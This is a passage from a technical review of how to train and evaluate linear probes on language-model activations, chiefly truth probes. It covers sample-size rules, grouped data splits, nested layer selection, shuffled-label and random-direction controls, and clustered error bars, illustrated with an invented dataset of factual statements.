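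| Property | Mixed samples needed to match one of the test kind | Share of the gain without the test kind | AUROC on other kinds after training on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

Probes for high-stakes situations gain little from training on more kinds of conversation, because one kind can largely replace another. Probes for instruction-following, however, need examples of each kind. Variety in the training data therefore helps more when probes transfer poorly between kinds.

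Checkervarty proposes a rule for estimating the first column from the last. With $K$ kinds and an average transfer AUROC of $T$, the number of mixed samples equivalent to one of the test kind is about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

This estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds with real samples, and for 8 of 13 with generated ones. It has not been tested on truth probes, but it can be applied to the transfer results reported earlier. The average transfer AUROC of 0.732 among the six datasets of honest and dishonest text that Al Zami and colleagues used gives $R \approx 3.7$. For types of truth between which transfer is almost perfect, $R$ would be close to 1. If the estimate holds for truth probes, a researcher building a detector for several kinds of lying would need many more examples than one interested only in plain factual statements.

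Some of the results compare different training sets of the same size. With 590 samples, prompting the generating models with the kinds of conversation to write raised the average AUROC for instruction-following from 0.71 to 0.84, but the average for harmful replies stayed at 0.89. These prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test data, so the increase reflects a closer match to that data as well as more variety.

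More training data sometimes made a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B generated the instruction-following samples without a description of the kinds, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 samples to 0.71 with 590. With the other three generating models, AUROC rose over the same range. The probe may have learned features specific to Llama's examples.

The small sample sizes need the same qualification as those of Liu and colleagues. Checkervarty used separate development sets of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, from the same sources as the test data, to decide when to stop training each probe. A probe with 80 training samples therefore also depended on hundreds of other labels, and someone who knew nothing about the text to be monitored could not reproduce this procedure.

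### What a sample-size curve measures

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets, several of which had true and false answers to questions. They used 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and treated 1,024 as enough for the probes to converge. Their main language model was Gemma-2-9B, and they compared logistic regression with four other classifiers.

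The experiments mainly tested whether probes would benefit from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On average, training probes on these features brought no improvement, even with very few examples.

A curve that has levelled off shows that more data from the same source would probably not improve the score much, but not that the probe has learned the intended property. In one dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A logistic-regression classifier trained on it responded most strongly to punctuation. Its score could level off at a high value without the classifier having learned much about how people and ChatGPT write.

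Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on eight datasets they had altered by, for example, translating the text or changing names. But they used only the standard training size, so the results don't show whether more training examples would have helped with the altered text.

Learning curves for unseen topics would also help to settle a disagreement about whether limited data explains failed transfer. Azizian and colleagues cite the low cosine similarities between their probes as evidence that it does not, but sampling error also lowers cosine similarity. It would be much better evidence if scores on the other tasks stopped rising as the training set grew.

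### Formal advice on sample size

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate the necessary sample size from learning theory. Their method is for comparing two set-ups, such as probes on two different language models:

1. Run both probes on a small pilot dataset and record their accuracies, $R_1$ and $R_2$.
2. Set the acceptable error to half the difference, $\varepsilon = |R_1 - R_2|/2$, so that errors of this size in both accuracies can't reverse their order.
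3. Find the number of training examples for which a mathematical bound keeps the error below $\varepsilon$.
4. Add validation and test data in the usual proportions.

The bound concerns the gap between the accuracy of the trained probe and that of the best probe in the same class. Solved for the number of training examples, it gives

$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

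Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of possible probes, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. The number of probes is finite because a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, which allows only $2^{32}$ values. For activations with 4,096 numbers, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, Zhu and colleagues calculate a figure of about 40,000 examples.

But this calculation undercounts the possible probes. It sets $|\mathcal{F}|$ to $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$, which would be right if only one of the 4,097 weights (including a constant term) could differ from zero. Since every weight can vary independently, $|\mathcal{F}|$ should be $(2^{32})^{4{,}097}$. With that value, the bound requires about 73 million examples instead of 40,000.

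Even the smaller recommendations were far larger than the experiments needed. In one test, Zhu and colleagues compared how well probes predicted a sentence's tense from the vectors of two language models, BERT and GloVe. Depending on the pilot data, the method recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples, but 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples were enough to detect the difference with a probability of at least 0.8. The recommendations varied so much because $n$ depends on the square of the difference measured in the pilot, which is uncertain. A pilot that underestimates the difference by a factor of three increases the recommendation ninefold.

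Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *OOD-Probe*, applied the method to probes that predict which domain an image came from, such as photographs or sketches. They calculated that an error of at most 2 percentage points would require 230,000 to 270,000 examples. They trained the probes on 320,000 but noted that most stopped improving with far fewer.

The bound gives such large numbers because it has to hold for every possible probe at once and for any source of data, including sources where truth labels have no simple relationship with the activations. It also depends on the total number of weights, even if the activations vary in only a few directions. The strict value of $\delta$ matters less, since raising it to 0.05 would reduce the 40,000 examples only to about 27,000. By comparison, estimating the accuracy of a single finished probe to within 2 points, with 95 per cent confidence,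 takes at most about 2,400 independent test statements.

A measured curve describes one source and one training method, so it can show that a few hundred examples are enough for that combination. But both the bound and an ordinary curve assume that the training and test examples come from the same source. If that source has a confound, the bound may only guarantee that the trained probe comes close to a probe that relies on the confound.

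A probe's accuracy on a new topic depends on the number of training topics as well as the number of rows. In principle, a researcher could apply the bound with $n$ as the number of topics, if those topics were drawn at random from all those of interest. With the 41 datasets that Liu and colleagues trained on, and the smaller count of possible probes, the permitted error would be 1.56. Accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing about a new topic, however many rows each dataset had.

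## How to split the data, run controls and report the score

A test score only shows how well a probe copes with whatever changed between its training and test data. Researchers therefore have to decide what should change before they split anything. "The probe detects truth" is too vague to test, but each of these claims has a matching test set:

| Claim | Test set |
|---|---|
| The probe works on new facts about familiar topics | Unseen facts from the training topics |
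| It works on new topics | Whole topics left out of training |
| It works on new sentence forms | A template, or all negations, left out of training |
| It works on text from elsewhere | Statements from another source, not used to train the probe or choose its settings |

An invented dataset can illustrate how to build these test sets. It has six topics with 50 entities each: cities and their countries, chemical elements and their symbols, novels and their authors, inventions and their inventors, animals and their classes, and companies and their founders. Each entity is paired with one right answer and one wrong one. Each pairing appears as both an affirmative and a negated statement, and each statement is worded in two ways. That makes eight rows per entity, 400 per topic and 2,400 in total, half of them true.

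### Labelling the rows

Before splitting, the researcher removes duplicates, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation, and checks any statement that appears with both labels. Paraphrases can stay, but each row needs labels that show which other rows it is linked to. For copper, four of the eight rows are:

| Statement | True? | Entity | Answer | Pair | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
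| Copper has the symbol Cu. | Yes | copper | Cu | copper–Cu | A, affirmative |
| Copper does not have the symbol Cu. | No | copper | Cu | copper–Cu | A, negated |
| Copper has the symbol Sn. | No | copper | Sn | copper–Sn | A, affirmative |
| Copper does not have the symbol Sn. | Yes | copper | Sn | copper–Sn | A, negated |

The other four rows repeat these in template B ("The symbol for copper is Cu"). Every row also has a topic label and a fact label. All eight rows share the same fact label because they all depend on copper's real symbol. An entity with two names, such as Ivory Coast and Côte d'Ivoire, needs a single label.

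### Keeping linked rows together

A grouped split puts all eight copper rows on the same side, which prevents the pair leakage that lowered Yen's accuracy to 0.244. But copper's wrong answer, Sn, is tin's right answer, so the copper and tin rows are linked too. If the researcher made the wrong answers by shuffling all 50 symbols, these links would form loops in which copper has tin's symbol, tin has lead's, and so on back to copper. Each loop has to stay on one side, and the largest loop in a random shuffle contains about 30 of the 50 elements on average.

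It is better to swap symbols between pairs of elements, so that copper gets Sn and tin gets Cu. The topic then has 25 connected groups of 16 rows, which divide evenly into five folds. Each symbol also appears equally often in true and false statements.

This doesn't work for cities if the dataset has ten countries with five cities each and the wrong countries are random. Nearly all the rows then belong to one connected group. The researcher can instead hold out one kind of link at a time:

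- For new cities, hold out all 80 rows about ten of the cities. Their countries still appear in training.
- For new countries, hold out every row that names either of two countries, which is also about 80 rows. Some of the cities in those rows still appear in training.

A probe can't score high on the first test by memorising cities, or on the second by memorising countries. Either score may still be somewhat too low, because the remaining links can connect rows with opposite labels.

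### Holding out topics and sources

To score the probe on familiar topics, the researcher trains it on four-fifths of the groups from all six topics, or 1,920 rows, and tests it on the rest. For leave-one-topic-out, the researcher trains it on 2,000 rows from five topics and tests it on the 400 rows of the sixth. The two training sets are almost the same size, so a large gap between the scores must come mainly from the change of topic. If the dataset gave each company's country instead of its founder, companies and cities would share answers, so the researcher should hold out both topics together.

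Claiming that a probe generalises across sentence forms requires a further test, such as training on template A and testing on template B, and claiming that it generalises to other text requires test data from another source. In this example, the other source is 30 encyclopaedia articles, which supply ten statements each, and two people have checked all 300 statements. Some of the articles should cover the six training topics, because if every topic were new, a low score could come from either the topic or the writing style.

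### Choosing layer, token, penalty and cut-off

Choosing a layer by its test score is also leakage. Suppose probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and a researcher tests each on 300 independent statements. If the probes' errors were unrelated, the highest measured accuracy would average about 85 per cent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the overestimate is smaller in practice.

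*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how much choosing the best layer inflates the score, using 45 pairs of true and false statements. It swapped the labels at random within each pair, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best of 29 layers. With these random labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. With the real labels it was 0.938, so choosing the layer cannot explain that result, although it could easily explain a score of 0.62.

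Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by making every choice within the training topics:

1. Set one topic aside, for example cities.
2. For each combination of layer, token and penalty, train on four of the other five topics and test on the fifth. Do this for each of the five in turn.
3. Choose the combination with the highest average AUROC.
4. Using the scores from those five tests, choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy.
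5. Train on all five topics with these settings, and test once on cities.
6. Repeat from the beginning with each of the other topics set aside.

Anything else the researcher estimates from data, such as the average activation that the probe subtracts, must also come from the training topics.

With 32 layers, two tokens and four penalties, there are 256 combinations. Each needs only 15 fits, one for each set of four training topics out of the six, because the same fit can be used whichever of the other two is the outer test topic. The total is 3,840 fits, plus six final ones.

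The inner tests should hold out topics because the layer with the highest accuracy on familiar data can be the wrong choice. When Yen trained probes on questions with conflicting passages, accuracy on new examples of the same kind was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On a different task, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Yen concluded that no rule for choosing the layer was reliable, so nested selection may also lead to a poor choice, but the reported score will then reflect the resulting loss in performance.

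If the six rounds choose different settings, the average score describes the whole procedure rather than any single probe. To build a probe for use, the researcher repeats steps 2 to 5 with all six topics as training data, which leaves only the encyclopaedia claims to test it.

Published work often chooses the layer less strictly. For their main results, Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each combination of method, language model and dataset, though they used a fixed layer for their transfer tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* first chose five layers by their average transfer score, then compared types of probe and ways of combining tokens at those layers. Bürger and colleagues and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* chose their layers using a measure of separation that depends on the truth labels, so this measure should also exclude the test topic.

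### Controls for wording and text probability

Careful splitting doesn't remove a cue that appears in both training and test data. The simplest control is a text-only classifier like Garg's, trained and tested on the same splits as the probe.

Suppose 30 of the 50 animals in the invented dataset are mammals, and "mammal" is the wrong answer for the other 20. A classifier can then use the word as a cue, like "solid" in the earlier example about elements, and be right 60 per cent of the time. This cue helps only if the training data includes animals, so the control must cover familiar topics as well as held-out ones.

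As a text-based check, Yen used a language model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. It compared claims with their source passages and separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.998. The labels depended on which year a claim contained, so they could almost be read from the text. Yen points out that the result shows the classes were easy to separate, not that the probe was weak.

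Another control uses activations from before the first layer, where each token's vector depends only on the token itself. If every statement ends in a full stop, the last token's vector is the same for all of them and the AUROC must be exactly 0.5. Any other value means there is a mistake in the code. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, the last token was part of the answer, and AUROC averaged 0.534 across six language models.

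To check whether a probe is measuring text probability rather than truth, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities that the language model assigns to a statement's tokens and uses the total as a score. The researcher should report this score's AUROC separately for affirmative and negated statements, because text probability often correlates with truth in opposite directions in the two forms. The most informative pairs are those where the model assigns the false statement a higher probability than its true counterpart, because a probe that measured only text probability would rank every such pair the wrong way round.

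### Shuffled labels

A null probe shows what score can arise without any connection to truth. One kind is trained on shuffled labels, but the shuffling has to preserve the links between rows. If each of the 2,400 labels were shuffled independently, a statement could get a different label from its paraphrase or the same label as its negation.

For each connected group, the researcher can instead toss a coin to decide whether to keep or reverse all the labels. If everything in a topic is connected, the researcher can toss a coin for each entity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar method for probes on small models that process sequences of symbols. It moved each sequence's labels as a block, and the control probes stayed at the accuracy expected with no real signal.

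With $B$ shuffles, of which $k$ score at least as high as the real probe, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

Each shuffle must repeat the search for the best settings. Vicidomini ran 200 shuffles, none of which matched the real score, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

A low p-value rules out chance but not a confound. The confounded probe in the earlier two-feature example would easily beat any shuffled-label probe.

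### Random directions and Yen's warning

The other kind of null probe is a random direction. Yen used both kinds to check a transfer result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to split biographies into single claims and was allowed to correct mistakes. Each biography contained an altered year. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. A probe trained on other data separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28.

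But 95 per cent of 1,000 random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at the same layer. The small number of claims does not explain this range, because 95 per cent of AUROCs would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 if the scores were unrelated to the labels and the claims were independent.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups had very different activations. Let $\delta$ be the difference between their average activations and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group. If scores are Gaussian, a direction $w$ has

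$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{T}\Sigma\,w}}\right).$$

If the variation within groups is spread over many directions, $w^{T}\Sigma w$ is similar for most random directions. The range of scores then depends mainly on the length of $\delta$ relative to the total spread, $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$. In the earlier example with 5,120 dimensions and $D = 4s$, this ratio is about 0.06, and 95 per cent of random directions would score between 0.47 and 0.53. Yen's range would require a ratio of about 0.97. At that ratio, almost any direction picks up part of the difference between the groups, and which group scores higher is random.

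Yen suggests a similar explanation but did not test it. The explanation fits another of Yen's results, in which probes trained directly on the claims had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. Such a probe is a useful reference because it shows how easy the test classes are to separate.

An AUROC of 0.98 is still above 0.91, so the null probes do not prove that the transfer was an accident. But Yen had tested 21 layers, which the Holm correction allows for by multiplying the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on. After the correction, only layer 28 was significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.02. When the random directions had the same covariance as the activations of the claims, the adjusted value was 0.15 and no layer was significant. The probe also failed the test Yen had set before running the nulls, which was to beat them at half the layers or more.

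The random directions should match how the probe was trained. When a mean-difference probe is trained on shuffled labels, its direction varies across shuffles with roughly the covariance of the training activations. Random directions drawn with that covariance are therefore a fairer comparison than directions with equal variance in every dimension. In Yen's data, layer 28 remained significant against both kinds of direction.

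The number of null probes also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 shuffled-label probes, Yen could not get a p-value below 1/101, which becomes 0.21 after multiplying by 21. Reaching 0.05 would require at least 419 shuffled-label probes.

### Control tasks and whether memorising is a fault

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

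| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes seem equally good on the real task, but the neural network memorises far more. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

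Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) ran the same check on a small neural-network probe in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. The probe scored 96 per cent on parts of speech and 63 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 33 points.

A probe can only guess the random control label of a word that was not in its training data, so a small training set limits the control score and can make selectivity look better. Researchers should therefore report how many test words also appear in the training data.

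Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to whole sentences. In the invented dataset, one could give each element a random label and use it for all of that element's rows. But this only measures memorisation if the same element appears in both training and test data. A grouped split prevents this, so the expected control score is 50 per cent for any probe, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50.

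*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to grouped data. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will make a direct answer succeed. Success is more likely with states from early in the reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. The real probes' average AUROC was 0.26 to 0.28 higher than that of the shuffled control, so position alone could not explain their performance. Shuffling truth labels within each topic would similarly show whether a truth probe does more than recognise topics with many true statements.

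Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes for high selectivity. They point out that the best possible method for a control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why memorising should count as a fault when learning words depends on it.

Their alternative treats probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Every probe gives a lower bound on it, and a more accurate probe gives a closer bound, so restricting the probe makes the estimate worse. Their baseline is a simplified version of the activations that keeps only the identity of each word. In English, the language model BERT's vectors gave 4.4 per cent more information about parts of speech than fixed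 word vectors, and 12.2 per cent more about grammatical relations.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for another reason. Its probing method scored 74 per cent on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests suggested that the method itself learned very little. A representation that identifies each word already contains the information needed to solve the control task, so a high control score may not mean that the probe itself learned the task.

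Belinkov cites later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and practice. The criteria still suggest different ways to choose a probe, and always preferring the most powerful one is a problem when the label is truth. Anyone who knows geography can judge "Paris is in France" from the words alone. With enough training data, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the geography itself, and its success would show nothing about the language model. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, in general, activations contain no more information about the label than the sentence does. They conclude that researchers need a better definition of how easy information is to extract.

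Memorising is harmless if a truth probe will only ever check a fixed list of facts. If it has to check new facts, a grouped split is a better safeguard than a selectivity target, because it stops memorised facts from raising the test score.

High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. But the confounded probe in the two-feature example would be highly selective, with almost perfect accuracy on the real labels and about 50 per cent on random ones.

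### Error bars for linked statements

If a probe labels a share $p$ of $n$ independent statements correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a probe with 80 per cent accuracy on 300 statements, the interval is ±4.5 percentage points.

The 300 encyclopaedia claims come from only 30 articles, however, and a probe that fails on one claim may well fail on others from the same article. With $m$ statements per group and a correlation $\rho$ between the results within a group, the standard error becomes

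$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the interval widens to ±8.7 points. The 300 claims are worth about 81 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for groups of any size that does not require a value for $\rho$. If $s_{i,c}$ is 1 when the probe is right about statement $i$ in group $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar s$ is the average, then

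$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^{2}}.$$

Miller applied the correction to tests of language models. For a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic. For a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

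In the invented dataset, a held-out topic such as elements has 400 rows but only 25 connected groups. At 80 per cent accuracy and with $\rho = 0.3$, the interval is ±9.2 points. Adding unlimited paraphrases of the same facts would only reduce it to ±8.6, while adding enough new facts to double the number of groups would reduce it to ±6.5.

Linked rows don't always widen the interval. If a probe's scores reverse under negation, each entity has about as many right answers as wrong ones, and the correlation within an entity is negative. Clustering also makes little difference when the groups are very small. One of Yen's tests had 67 positive claims about 63 people, and its interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without.

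AUROC compares pairs of statements, so the confidence interval formulas for accuracy do not apply to it. The usual solution is a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of resampling. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can fail with few data points, even after the clustering correction. It got better results from a Bayesian model of the groups.

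For a claim about new topics, the topics themselves are the sample. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out scores for Llama-2-7b were 92, 89, 69, 78, 87 and 83 per cent. Their mean is 83 and their standard deviation is 8.4. With only six values, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, which gives

$$83 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{8.4}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 83 \pm 9.$$

This interval is for the average over all topics of this kind. The range for a single new topic is much wider, 83 ± 23 points, so a score in the 60s would not be surprising. Both ranges assume that the six topics are a random sample of the topics of interest, which they aren't. The six scores are also not fully independent, because any two of the probes share most of their training topics.

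When researchers test two classifiers on the same statements, they should calculate the difference between the two results for each statement, then the standard error of those differences. Suppose a truth probe and a text-only classifier each have a standard error of 2.3 points, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the difference is then ±4.5 points, compared with ±6.4 if the correlation is ignored.

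### Reporting the scores side by side

A single average would hide most of what these tests reveal. For the invented dataset, a report could give the following accuracies:

| Topic | Familiar topic, text only | Familiar topic, probe | Topic held out, probe | Held out, affirmative | Held out, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 50% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| Elements | 51% | 93% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
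| Novels | 49% | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Inventions | 50% | 94% | 86% | 91% | 81% |
| Animals | 60% | 96% | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Companies | 50% | 95% | 87% | 92% | 82% |
| Average | 52% | 95% | 85% | 91% | 79% |

When each topic counts as one observation, the average held-out accuracy is 85 ± 7 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the encyclopaedia claims is 80 ± 8.7 per cent. These results are consistent with either no further loss of accuracy on outside text or a large one.

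The 95 per cent average is evidence only about new facts on familiar topics. For animals, even that evidence should be treated with caution because of the "mammal" cue. The low score on negated elements is a reason to check the individual errors before using the probe on new scientific topics.

Separate scores for affirmative and negated statements matter most when a probe ranks true statements above false ones in one group but below them in the other. Vicidomini trained a direction on affirmative statements and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The two scores average 0.53, which is about what a probe that had learned nothing would get.

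A full report would add the AUROC for each column, the numbers of rows and connected groups, the settings chosen in each round and the range of the null probes. Yen also recommends showing the scores for every layer.

### Costs and common practice

| Step | Cost | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for facts, entities and answers | None if a program writes the statements, otherwise hours of work by hand | Recommended |
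| Grouped split | No extra computing, but some rows may be unusable | Used by Yen and Vicidomini; random splits of rows are still common |
| Leave-one-topic-out | One fit per topic | Common since Azaria and Mitchell |
| Outside source | People have to find and check claims | Fairly common, often with automatic labels |
| Nested choice of settings | 3,846 fits in the example | Mainly recommended; simpler selection is common |
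| Text-only classifier and text probability | Usually minutes | Recommended, sometimes used |
| Shuffled labels with a full search | About 770,000 fits for 200 shuffles | Recommended, rarely done in full |
| Random directions | Little, because they need no training | Recommended by Yen |
| Clustered error bars | Seconds to minutes | Recommended by Miller, sometimes used |

Poulis and colleagues, for instance, used a simple 70/30 split of each dataset.

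Storage is rarely a problem. Activations for all 2,400 statements, at 32 layers and two tokens, take up about 1.3 gigabytes if each activation has 4,096 16-bit numbers. The language model needs to process each statement only once, because every probe can use the saved activations. Yen's whole analysis of null probes took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

The full search with shuffled labels is the main exception. At a tenth of a second per fit, 200 shuffles would take about 21 hours. Mean-difference probes are much faster because they need only averages. A researcher can also avoid the search by using a separate dataset to choose the layer, token and penalty in advance. Leave-one-topic-out then takes six fits, and 200 shuffles take 1,200 fits, though the chosen layer may not be the best for the new data.
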